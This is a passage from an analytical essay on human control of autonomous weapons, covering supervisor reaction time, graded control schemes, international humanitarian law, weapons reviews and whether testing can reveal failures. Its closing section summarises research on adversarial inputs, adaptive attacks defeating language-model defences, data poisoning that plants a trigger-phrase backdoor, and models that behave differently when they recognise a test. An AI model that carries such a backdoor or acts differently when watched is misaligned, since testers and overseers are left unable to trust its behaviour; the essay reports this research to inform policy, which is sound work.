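All five conditions have to hold at once, but some measures of control obscure this. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) rates human control as a weighted score, with illustrative weights of 0.25 for understanding the system, 0.25 for predicting it, 0.30 for being able to override it, 0.10 for having time to intervene and 0.10 for being able to audit its decisions afterwards. With these weights, a weapon that left its supervisor no time to intervene could still score 0.90 out of 1. A weighted score is unsuitable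 for a fail-safe because a person with no time to intervene cannot use the rest.

Describing a human as "in the loop" can also obscure a missing condition. An essay in Providence (2024) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then finds the aircraft with its own radar and works out how to hit it. Whether the pilot is in the loop depends on whether the loop includes the decision to fire or only the missile's flight. A fail-safe's value depends on how late somebody can still stop the attack. Scharre pointed out in an interview for Metis, *What degree of human involvement should there be in the use of force?* (2021), that many "fire and forget" weapons cannot be recalled after launch. The pilot's approval therefore gives no protection against a fault that appears during the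 flight, though it limits the damage to one missile.

### Ninety seconds

Suppose a weapon attacks every 20 seconds and starts to choose the wrong targets. Stopping it takes 90 seconds: 60 for its supervisor to notice, 20 to decide, and 10 for the command to arrive and take effect. After the first wrong attack, the weapon makes four more, at 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds. The number of extra attacks is the delay divided by the interval between attacks, rounded down.

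If 50 copies share the fault and attack at the same pace, they make 200 extra attacks in addition to the 50 that revealed the problem, assuming a single command stops them all. If the supervisor has to stop them one at a time, at ten seconds each, the last copy runs eight minutes longer than the first, and the extra attacks total about 800 if the ammunition lasts.

Slightly faster intervention may not prevent any attacks. A faster link that saves five seconds still leaves four extra attacks per weapon, because the fourth comes at 80 seconds, before the supervisor can intervene. Changing the weapon helps more. If it attacks only once every two minutes, the supervisor can stop it before the second attack. If it carries only two shots, it can make at most one extra attack, even if the supervisor never intervenes.

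*Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or the scope of decisions of any system that acts faster than people can react, until a supervisor can keep up. A designer can do this for a drone that hunts parked vehicles, but it is much harder for a missile defence, which has to respond before the incoming missiles arrive.

Adding people is the other obvious remedy, but it soon becomes expensive. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

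people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

By this standard, a single drone with one payload, such as a weapon, needs three people, and 50 such drones need 101. Employing that many people would defeat much of the purpose of buying the drones. An army that gives one supervisor 50 armed drones falls far short of the standard.

### Fitting the control to the weapon

Requiring a person to approve every shot could make a ship's missile defence useless, but accepting a supervisor as enough in every case would allow the 200 extra attacks. Several proposals fall between these two rules and vary the amount of control with the weapon and the setting.

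In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three roles: to act as a fail-safe that prevents breaches of the law of war, to ensure that someone is accountable for the attack, and to ensure that a moral agent makes any decision affecting people's lives, bodies or property. They reject a Dutch proposal under which commanders would exercise control mainly while planning an attack, because it leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch. They also reject applying one strict rule to all weapons, because lighter control may be enough for some defensive ones.

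Their scheme has five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

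Levels 1 and 2 are the default. A weapon may operate with less control only if states have agreed on an exception, in the form of an if-then rule. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level. For example, *if* a weapon defends a crewed ship or base, *then* level 4 may be enough. Level 3 may be enough for targets that planners already know about, or for new targets in simple surroundings where a person confirms that there are no civilians. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making count in favour of stricter control. Level 5 is never acceptable.

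Boulanin and colleagues offer a set of measures to combine rather than a series of ranked levels. Militaries can limit the weapon's types of target, its firepower, and the area and time in which it operates, and can set conditions under which it shuts itself down. They can control the environment by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones. They can also have trained people supervise the weapon, with the power to intervene.

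Most situations call for all three kinds of measure, and where one is weak the others have to be stricter. If the enemy may jam the link, the weapon needs a narrower range of targets and a built-in way to shut down. No measure is reliable by itself. For example, the fences and warning signs that armies have put around minefields proved ineffective at protecting civilians.

The two proposals disagree about unsupervised weapons. Boulanin and colleagues think a weapon aimed only at objects might need no supervisor in some narrow circumstances, if limits on the weapon and its surroundings make the user certain enough that it will not harm civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow this. Their rule is safer against unknown failures, since limiting a weapon's targets helps little if its software cannot recognise them properly. But the rule comes close to banning autonomous weapons in places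 such as the deep sea, where supervision may be impossible and civilians are few.

Blanchard and colleagues convert similar facts into a risk rating. Their illustrative grid has five grades of harm, from minimal to major, and five bands of likelihood, each 20 percentage points wide. Each square is rated as negligible, low, high or extreme risk. Comparing these ratings with the risk a community is willing to accept would help to decide the safeguards, from a voluntary code of conduct to a complete ban.

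The grid is too coarse for rare disasters. Major harm with a likelihood below 20 percent counts as a "low" risk, so a fleet with a 1 percent chance of making a thousand wrong attacks on a mission would be rated low. The scheme partly corrects for this. When the knowledge behind an estimate is weak, an assessor can treat the event as one band higher, which moves the same fleet from low to high. For a poorly understood weapon, the quality of the evidence may therefore matter more than the estimate.

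To weigh a weapon's risks against its military value, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × P₁) / (C × P₂)

In this formula, I is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to spare civilians, and C is how important the weapon is to a competing interest, such as national security. P₁ and P₂ are how much the community values the principle and the interest in general. A high W means the principle should prevail and the community should tolerate little risk. The formula comes without numbers because any choice of them could seem arbitrary. People can use it to see what they disagree about, but not to settle the disagreement.

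### A ship and a city

Applied to a missile defence on a ship in the open sea and an anti-personnel drone in a city, the three schemes give roughly these answers:

| Scheme | Missile defence at sea | Anti-personnel drone in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Level 4: the crew watches and can override | Level 1 or 2: a person chooses every target |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Only incoming weapons as targets, warnings to other ships and aircraft, and a crew that can switch it off | Close supervision at least, and probably a person in direct control of each attack |
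| Blanchard and colleagues | A powerful weapon, but few civilians within reach and decades of experience behind the estimate | A small warhead, but many civilians within reach and weak knowledge, which raises the rating |

They agree about the ship largely because of where it is. Few civilians are nearby, the crew can keep most of them away by radio, and a missile coming in at high speed looks like little else. The crew is also close enough to cut the power. Much of this changes when the ship enters a harbour beside an airport, even though the gun and its software stay the same. An exception therefore has to cover a particular use of a weapon.

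Nobody can clear a city in the same way, and the legal status of the people in it can change. A fighter may drop his rifle and raise his hands after the drone first detects him but before it fires. Limits on area and time would reduce the number of people at risk, but would not help the drone identify which of them it may lawfully attack.

Speed is also a weak reason to remove the person here because, as Scharre observes, the time a defender needs to approve an attack matters little against people on foot. Jamming is a more serious problem, because an army that requires approval loses the use of the drone whenever the enemy jams its radio. All three schemes imply that the army should accept this loss and have the drone land or fly home.

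In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", modelled on how many Western armies already lead soldiers. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves subordinates to work out the rest.

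This style of command works with soldiers because they share the commander's understanding of the purpose. A sergeant who has orders to attack a barracks and finds a school there knows that the order no longer fits that purpose. A machine with an undiscovered fault may not distinguish the school from the barracks. Hepworth and colleagues judge that several principles of this style of command apply to machines only in some contexts. Command may be a good way to decide what a weapon should do, but a person still has to notice when the weapon does something else.

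### Taking back control of a running weapon

Jensen and Sharp, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, expect states to field fully autonomous weapons sooner or later, and assume that those states will first have confirmed that the weapons can comply with the law. They argue that unforeseen situations will still call for human judgement, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 did, so designers should build in "reentry" command pathways through which a person can override the weapon or at least turn it off. They add that no responsible commander wants a weapon without such a pathway, and that a commander who cannot switch a weapon off cannot fairly be held responsible for its errors.

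A re-entry pathway gives a person a means of stopping the weapon but does not meet the other four conditions. A person returning to the loop has to work out what the weapon has been doing and why, and it may still be attacking in the meantime. It would be safer to separate stopping the weapon from taking it over, so that it ceases fire at the first command and the person then has time to assess the situation. The European Union's AI Act does not cover military AI, but it has a similar requirement for high-risk civilian systems. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that human overseers must be able to interrupt such a system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

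If people depend on a system, a human fail-safe must provide a way to carry on after stopping it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to operate without it. For example, if a ship's missile defence misbehaves during an attack, the captain can realistically shut it down only if the ship has another defence, or if the faulty one can fall back to a simpler mode in which the crew approves each shot.

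Jensen and Sharp also worry that people will not dare to intervene. The better the weapon's record, the more its operators will doubt themselves when they think it is wrong. States should therefore make clear that they want operators to intervene, and train them to do so. But Jensen and Sharp would hold a person responsible for an unjustified intervention that stops the weapon from working properly or makes matters worse. Someone whose decision was reasonable at the time would not be liable, whatever the result.

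This is fair in principle, since an operator who shuts down a working defence may get people killed. But it could discourage the interventions that Jensen and Sharp want. An operator who overrides the weapon has to defend a personal judgement, while one who lets it continue can point to its excellent record. A military that wants its operators to act as fail-safes would have to examine failures to intervene as closely as mistaken interventions, and give operators the benefit of the doubt when they stop an attack.

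### Grading risks that nobody can estimate

Blanchard and colleagues' grid requires a likelihood for every event, but nobody has reliable likelihoods for AI weapons. They acknowledge that assessors may assign likelihoods subjectively and that two regulators could rate the same weapon differently. Critics can object that any graded scheme has this problem, and that using guesses could make a dangerous weapon look officially safe.

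Amoroso and Tamburrini can answer that their scheme starts from strict control and relaxes it only for agreed exceptions. Without a good estimate there is no exception, so a person stays in charge. In most cases their if-then rules also depend on facts that people can check without knowing an error rate, such as whether a weapon aims at missiles or at people, and whether it operates at sea or in a town.

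An army could also calculate the possible damage, and set a limit on it, without knowing how likely the fault is. The figure of 200 extra attacks came from the number of weapons, their rate of fire and the supervisor's delay, all of which an army can measure before it sends the weapons out. The result would still depend on an honest estimate of the delay, and 90 seconds might be optimistic for an unfamiliar failure that looks like normal operation.

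The strict default works well for the drone in the city, where waiting for a person may spare civilians, though the attacker loses some opportunities. It is less convincing for defensive weapons, because too much human control can also kill people if it lets a missile through. Decades of use support the exception for ships' guns. A new missile defence that relied on a learned model would have no such record, and its designers would have to choose between a person who may be too slow and a machine that may be wrong, without a reliable estimate of how dangerous the machine is.

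## The case for technology-neutral rules

Proposals to fit human control to the weapon all assume that the law should specify what role a person must play, but many lawyers and most major military powers disagree. They point out that international humanitarian law (IHL) already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a lawful target and attacks likely to do excessive harm to civilians, whether a person or a machine does the aiming. They argue that this already makes an unreliable weapon illegal wherever its unreliability matters. Because a reliable weapon spares civilians as well as a person would, they see requiring human control as protecting nobody, and as causing civilian deaths if people make more mistakes than the machine.

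Anderson and Waxman (2017) argue in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* that the core principles of IHL concern effects, namely whom an army attacks and how much everyone else suffers. A requirement of "meaningful human control" instead concerns how the weapon works. The weapons under the closest human control may not do the least harm, so Anderson and Waxman want any new standard to "reject any a priori preference for human over machine". They compare autonomous weapons to driverless cars and surgical robots, and suggest that if such machines prove safer than people, the public may come to think it wrong for an army *not* to use them.

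They also distrust the phrase because everyone can accept it. The United States could say its weapons already have the proper amount of human control. Campaigners would read the phrase as a ban on every truly autonomous weapon, and some countries would endorse it while secretly building such weapons.

IHL governs more than the effects of an attack. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify their targets, and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, places some of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that people have to judge whether an attack is lawful, even if machines handle some of the technical tasks. Trumbull (2020), who defends existing law in *Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that its duties fall on humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. Both camps therefore want a human to make the legal judgement, but they disagree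 about how much a person can settle before activating the weapon and whether a treaty should set the limits.

### The weapons review

The first legal check comes before a weapon reaches any soldier. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Anderson and Waxman give three grounds on which a weapon fails outright:

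- By its nature, nobody can direct it at military targets rather than civilians.
- It causes soldiers needless suffering, like shells full of glass that X-rays cannot find in a wound.
- Nobody can control its harmful effects, as with a virus.

Reviewers look at a weapon's intended uses, since soldiers can misuse almost anything. Few weapons fail review, and Anderson and Waxman see no reason why autonomy alone should make one fail. Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as allowing its use at sea but not near a port.

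The ICRC applies the same law and reaches a much stricter result. It argues that using a weapon whose behaviour users cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing", which makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. Weapons whose software keeps learning during an attack would probably fail for this reason. Both readings are technology-neutral, and Article 36 does not settle which is right, although one allows most AI weapons with conditions and the other could block many of them.

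The technology-neutral case relies heavily on these reviews, although states judge their own weapons and rarely publish the results. Only a minority of states have publicly described a standing procedure. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews. Anderson and Waxman ask critics to show how the present system has failed. The challenge is fair, but people outside a defence ministry can hardly answer it while the reviews stay secret.

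Unlike a rifle, a weapon that relies on a learned model may change with every software update. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat its review of a weapon whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks its targets. States were still arguing about this in Geneva in September 2026. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript of one session, Mexico shared Belgium's concern about the word "substantial" in the draft passage on reviews, presumably because a government could call an important update minor. Mexico also wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

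Anderson and Waxman accept that lawyers will have to start work at the design stage and that engineers may need new forms of testing. But a small change in training data can unintentionally alter what a model recognises, so it is hard to know beforehand which updates are minor.

### A weapon that is wrong 2 percent of the time

Once a weapon has passed its review, a commander must decide whether to use it in a particular place. Take a drone that hunts armoured vehicles. Tests show that it recognises 95 percent of them, but also that it mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. Those figures alone cannot tell the commander whether an attack would be lawful, because the answer depends on how many civilians are nearby. The share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles is

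(f × C) / (f × C + d × M)

where f is the rate of false alarms, C the number of civilian vehicles in the area, d the rate at which the drone recognises armoured vehicles, and M the number of those. With 20 armoured vehicles, and enough drones to inspect every vehicle once and strike whatever they recognise, the results are:

| Place | Civilian vehicles | Armoured vehicles hit | Civilian vehicles hit | Civilian share of strikes |
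|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 5 | 19 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Small town | 200 | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| City | 2,000 | 19 | 40 | 68% |

These figures understate the drone's risk to civilians. If it looked at each civilian vehicle ten times and its errors were independent, it would attack about 18 percent of them instead of 2 percent.

The table also helps with the rule on doubt. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and a similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. On the ICRC's reading, an attacker with slight doubt may still attack if there are enough signs, in that situation, to justify it.

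A commander using an autonomous weapon has to ask this before launch, about vehicles nobody has seen yet. The last column of the table is a rough measure of the doubt. In the city, a vehicle the drone selects is more likely to be civilian than military, so it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully launch the drone there. In the desert, the chance that the vehicle is civilian is about 1 in 190, and few lawyers would object to a launch. The town, at about 1 in 6, is the difficult case, because IHL sets no percentage and two lawyers who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether a launch would be lawful.

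The commander must also take feasible precautions, which can change the figures a great deal. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Trumbull imagines a similar drone that recognises armoured vehicles 99 percent of the time but also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. Trumbull would fly this seemingly illegal weapon at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are usually parked. A smaller warhead would protect people near a real target. Flying at night and keeping away from schools reduce the number of buses the drone will meet and the number of people in them, even though the drone gets no better at recognising buses.

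A careful commander can evidently limit the harm from a flawed weapon, but only if someone has found the flaw. Trumbull's commander knows to avoid schools only because the testers tried the drone on school buses. If the drone also mistook ambulances for armoured vehicles and nobody had checked, the same commander might fly it over a hospital all night. War also changes where things are, and a town under attack may use its school buses to evacuate families after dark.

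The ICRC adds that a self-deactivation device does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. That duty can also require a commander to prefer a weapon that a person can still stop, so technology-neutral law may sometimes require a human supervisor even though no rule mentions autonomy.

Proportionality must also be assessed. Wrecking four civilian vehicles in the town might not be "excessive" relative to destroying 19 armoured ones if the battle were important enough. Lawyers can disagree about whether foreseeable mistakes count in this calculation or only under the duty to verify targets.

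### When nobody knows the error rate

The opening argument divides weapons into reliable and unreliable ones. The precautionary case is mostly about weapons whose reliability in war nobody knows.

One possible reply is that existing law bars these weapons too. The ICRC holds that activating a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. Trumbull's standard is less strict, requiring soldiers to make a reasonable, good-faith assessment from the information they have or should have. Soldiers always act on incomplete information, and IHL does not make them liable for every civilian they harm.

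A test of reasonable care works well when people have experience to draw on. An artillery officer, for example, has tables that show how widely shells scatter. But when an enemy is trying to fool a new learned recogniser, one careful officer might guess that the weapon will attack 0.1 percent of civilian vehicles, and another might guess 30 percent. In the city, those rates would mean 2 and 600 wrong strikes. Both officers could be honest and well informed, so a court would struggle to say which was unreasonable.

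Their disagreement would not matter on an empty stretch of sea, because even a 30 percent error rate would harm no civilians where there are none. A commander who does not know the error rate can therefore still obey the law by keeping the weapon away from civilians. Anderson and Waxman's examples of suitable settings fit this approach: anti-submarine warfare, air combat over open water, and tank battles in uninhabited desert. They also suggest that an army could set a weapon not to fire if it detects any civilian, which is stricter than the law requires. That setting helps less than it seems to, because the weapon may fail to detect civilians.

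The ICRC wants a treaty to turn much the same advice into binding rules. Under the treaty, autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only where there are no civilians, with limits on time, area and the number of strikes. The two camps are fairly close on where these weapons should be used, but further apart on who should decide when evidence is missing. Existing law leaves that decision to the state or commander who wants to use the weapon, and holds them responsible only for what they knew or should have known. A state that tests less may therefore gain more freedom, unless somebody can show what it should have found out.

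Some of the dangers in the precautionary case also fall largely outside IHL. The law of targeting does little to protect pilots from their own side's missile batteries. It also does not forbid a strike that hits a military target but starts an accidental war, although the separate law on when states may use force might.

Proportionality also concerns the harm an attacker *expects* from a particular attack, so a lawyer who examines one attack at a time could easily miss the danger of a rare flaw that a whole fleet shares. Even if a human role did nothing for the interests that IHL protects, it might still prevent friendly fire, accidental wars and fleet-wide failures.

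### Who answers for the mistake

A commander who knows about the school buses and launches the drone over a busy road in daylight may be guilty of a war crime. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, commanders are also responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But a drone cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only to the people involved with it. If all of them took reasonable care and the failure was new, there may be nobody to prosecute.

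Anderson and Waxman think critics make too much of the difficulty of holding someone criminally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Criminal trials are only one way of enforcing the law of war, and Anderson and Waxman argue that the law has had most effect through pressure on states and armed groups as a whole. They would not give up a weapon that reduced deaths just to ensure that someone could always be put on trial. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, likewise calls the problem of "accountability gaps" significantly overstated, and sees no significant difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons in terms of criminal responsibility.

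Soldiers' honest mistakes usually go unpunished as well, but state responsibility does not fully solve the problem. A state owes compensation when its forces violate IHL, but there may have been no violation if careful people activated the weapon and it failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. The standard that excuses the commander would then often excuse the state too. Governments could change this by agreeing to pay for any civilian harm their autonomous weapons cause, even if nobody was careless. That would not require a human in the loop, but it would be a special rule for one kind of weapon, which advocates of technology-neutral rules want to avoid.

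Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, has argued for placing more of the responsibility on the officials who develop and buy a weapon. Commanders normally make soldiers obey the law by training and disciplining them, but they cannot do this with a weapon whose behaviour engineers settled years before. In his view, the officials should therefore validate the weapon's ability to comply before the army fields it, and answer for that judgement. Heller would similarly replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Both proposals suit the technology-neutral view because a person remains responsible without having to watch each attack, but both depend on tests good enough to justify the certification.

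### Programming as a form of control

The legal scholar Tim McFarland is associated with the more radical argument that an autonomous weapon is already under human control. A post on the ICRC's law blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, explains that people write the software that determines when the weapon attacks. An army deciding whether to use such a weapon is therefore choosing between a decision that a person makes live and a decision process that people specified earlier. On this view, meaningful control means whatever combination of human and technical measures keeps an operation within the law and the commander's intentions, with or without a person in or on the loop.

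The argument helps correct the idea that machines "take over" decisions. It also separates whether a weapon is under control from whether a human should be involved, two questions that people often confuse. The post suggests that someone who wants a human involved for the sake of dignity can ask for that directly, without claiming that the weapon would be out of control without one.

But the post says that software determines the weapon's behaviour "barring malfunctions", and the precautionary argument is about malfunctions. The claim also fits written rules better than learned ones, because engineers have hardly specified a model's decisions if they cannot tell what criteria it has learned.

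Readers of the post raised a similar objection about weapons that keep learning. The reply was that developers would have to limit in advance what a weapon could learn and prove that everything within those limits was acceptable. The post's author admitted it was still unclear whether lawyers would need to review each newly learned behaviour separately or review the learning process itself.

### Real soldiers and imaginary ones

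Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, is unaffected by fear or anger, and always does what they intend. Decades of psychological research show that real people are not like this, especially in danger. Bias, exhaustion and rage all distort their judgement. Heller concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with IHL better than human soldiers ever have.

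The first half of this argument is persuasive, because nobody should hold a weapon to a standard of perfection that no infantry unit has ever met. The second half, "only a matter of time", is a prediction, and it is open to the same objection that Anderson and Waxman made to the other side. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch suggested that fully autonomous weapons would be incapable of following the law. Anderson and Waxman objected that nobody has solid grounds for such sweeping claims about the future of technology, and treated the matter as an open question.

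Human weakness is also not enough to establish Heller's conclusion. Those who want a human fail-safe usually want a machine and a person together, so the soldier's faults matter only if they make the combination worse than the machine alone. That can happen, for instance when a frightened operator overrides a correct decision. But a tired operator who catches one bad strike in three is still worth having if they rarely block a good one. Comparing average accuracy also leaves out the danger of a flaw that every machine shares.

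According to Heller, the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons is that machines that reduce casualties may make it easier for democracies to go to war. But Heller replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

### Do specific rules age badly?

Anderson and Waxman also worry that a treaty written before the weapons are built will probably consist of generalities, and IHL already has enough general principles. Starting formal negotiations too early also tends to lock governments into rigid positions. Anderson and Waxman would prefer the United States and its allies to share legal views and technical practices informally for some years before turning the results into a treaty. They admit that this would take more openness than these governments would like. It would also let the countries with the most advanced weapons write the first draft of the rules.

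Definitions can also cover more than anyone intended. Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition of "fully autonomous" weapons included those with a human on the loop if supervision was too limited for the person to really intervene. Read strictly, this might include a ship's missile defence whose crew has only seconds to intervene. A ban based on this definition could then remove a system that protects people and rarely endangers civilians.

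Trumbull reports that military powers also object that private companies develop much of the technology for civilian purposes, so a ban would be hard to verify or enforce. This is a serious difficulty for any rule about human control, because a drone that needs human approval and one that does not might differ only in one software setting. But outsiders cannot easily check whether a commander took feasible precautions either, and armies are still expected to take them.

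History offers some support for specific rules. The ICRC points out that governments renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and later banned blinding lasers, in both cases before armies had used them in battle. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, before most of them agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. IHL's general rules already applied to mines, but most governments decided that those rules were not enough. The ban left anti-vehicle mines legal, so armies could still use related technology against equipment. Anderson and Waxman can fairly reply that such treaties are exceptions and that general law governs the great majority of weapons.

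A rule can also be specific without depending on a particular technology. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by what they do, so its definition need not change when the software does. Its proposed treaty would require supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible", with a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism where supervision is impossible. A ship's missile defence could probably stay in service under those terms. The objection that rules become outdated is stronger against a rule that fixes one human role for every weapon than against limits on targets, places and duration.

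Human Rights Watch (2026) made the opposite complaint in January, that the prohibitions in a draft text in Geneva largely repeated existing IHL. It wanted more specific prohibitions, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### Why the United States opposes new rules

American diplomats have argued for years that states should work out what existing law requires before they write more of it. The United States' *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, assumes that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and says that understanding how it applies will take much more work. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), another statement from the same month, describes using the technology for humanitarian and security benefits as one of the main challenges. On the American view, then, a rule that delayed these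 weapons could itself lead to civilian deaths.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes the arguments US delegates made in March 2025 and March 2026. They said that IHL already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinguishing targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. They argued that a fixed standard of control would put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored it. In their view, responsibility already lies with the people who design, approve and use a weapon, and too much talk about controlling machines could obscure this. They also stressed that the right amount of human involvement varies. A defence against incoming drones, for example, may need less live human input than a loitering munition over a city.

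The point about variety is sound, and graded schemes of human control allow for it. The argument about enemies has no bearing on whether neutral rules protect civilians as well as specific ones do, and it would count against any restraint that an opponent might ignore, including much of existing IHL. The argument about responsibility shows whom to blame after a failure, but blaming them does not stop a weapon that is attacking the wrong targets.

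In 2026 the US delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith means honesty, and a commander can honestly trust an unreliable weapon. Much would therefore depend on how strictly courts and armies interpreted "care". The Pentagon showed the same confidence that existing law sets the right limits when it insisted that Anthropic permit any lawful use of its models.

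Russia also maintains that existing law is enough, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Austria's delegate warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. The drone in the town shows how this could happen even if every state acts in good faith. One government could test the drone, find the 2 percent error rate and keep it out of the town, while another could send it in without ever having tested it on civilian vehicles. Both could believe they were following the same law.

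## Whether testing can find the failures before use

The government that kept its drone out of the town could do so only because it had a figure, 2 percent, that it trusted. The technology-neutral case relies heavily on such figures. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter by the US government commission NSCAI, concludes that armed forces can lawfully use "properly designed and tested" autonomous weapons if a human commander or operator authorises their use. American officials have repeatedly made a similar claim in the UN talks, according to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics.

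If testers can establish a reliable upper limit on how often a weapon fails, a commander can combine that figure with the number of civilians nearby and apply the existing law. Without such a limit, the reviewer who approves the weapon is partly guessing, which strengthens the case for a precautionary rule. Whether testers can establish one depends largely on the kind of failure they are looking for.

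### How AI systems fail

A learned model makes accurate predictions only when new data resemble its training data, as the Hungarian site Corvinák explains. A mismatch between the two is called *distribution shift*. Defense One reported in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force program did well at finding a single missile viewed at a slant. On data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time, while its own confidence scores suggested 90 percent. Nobody had attacked the program, and snow or a new camera can have the same effect. Testers will find the problem only if they think of the new conditions and can reproduce them.

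A *deceptive input* is something an opponent has arranged to cause a mistake. Deceptive inputs can fool learned models even when they would not fool a person. In 2017, researchers at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle whose surface pattern led an image classifier to label it a rifle from most angles. Attackers have kept up as models have improved. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

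The inventors had tested their defences against existing attacks, and the new attacks came afterwards. An army that tests a weapon before sending it to war is in the same position. The comparison has limits, because the systems tested were language models and the attackers could try as often as they liked. An enemy who has captured a few drones could also practise on them, but an enemy without any gets far fewer attempts.

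Attackers can also corrupt the data a model is trained on, which is called *data poisoning*. Texas National Security Review's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* warned some years ago that this could make AI systems even worse at handling unfamiliar situations. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of several sizes on data that included planted documents. About 250 were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. That number hardly changed between the smallest model, with 600 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the largest, with 13 billion, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text.

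The poisoned models worked normally until a prompt contained the trigger phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase could have run thousands of ordinary trials without seeing anything wrong. The phrase only made the models produce gibberish, which is harmless, and armies may guard their data better than companies that collect text from the internet.

*Compromised software* is a more familiar problem. Even if the model is sound, an intruder can change the program around it, the updates or the commands it receives. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, described a two-person team that got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Engineers can detect altered code without relying on statistics, by having the weapon check a cryptographic signature before it loads any software. The signature confirms that the code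 is what the testers approved, but not that the approved code works properly.

Language models also make reasoning errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that in 8 percent of wrong answers, the model overlooked the detail that made the question different and instead solved a well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. A weapon might similarly overlook a white flag on an otherwise ordinary army truck. Some smaller models worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different answer. Some language models can also recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use.

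### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon has a fixed chance p of attacking the wrong target in any trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p) to the power n. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or ten wrongful attacks in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the trials cannot show that.

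The number of trials needed rises quickly as the ceiling on the failure rate is lowered. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the testers need about 47,000 in all to support the same claim. That many trials may be affordable for software that sorts stored images, but hardly for a missile that is destroyed in each one.

A weapon that sometimes fails needs more trials than one with a clean record. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, uses a standard formula for this. To measure a failure rate of about p to within a margin of d, at 95 percent confidence, testers need roughly

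n ≈ 3.84 × p / d²

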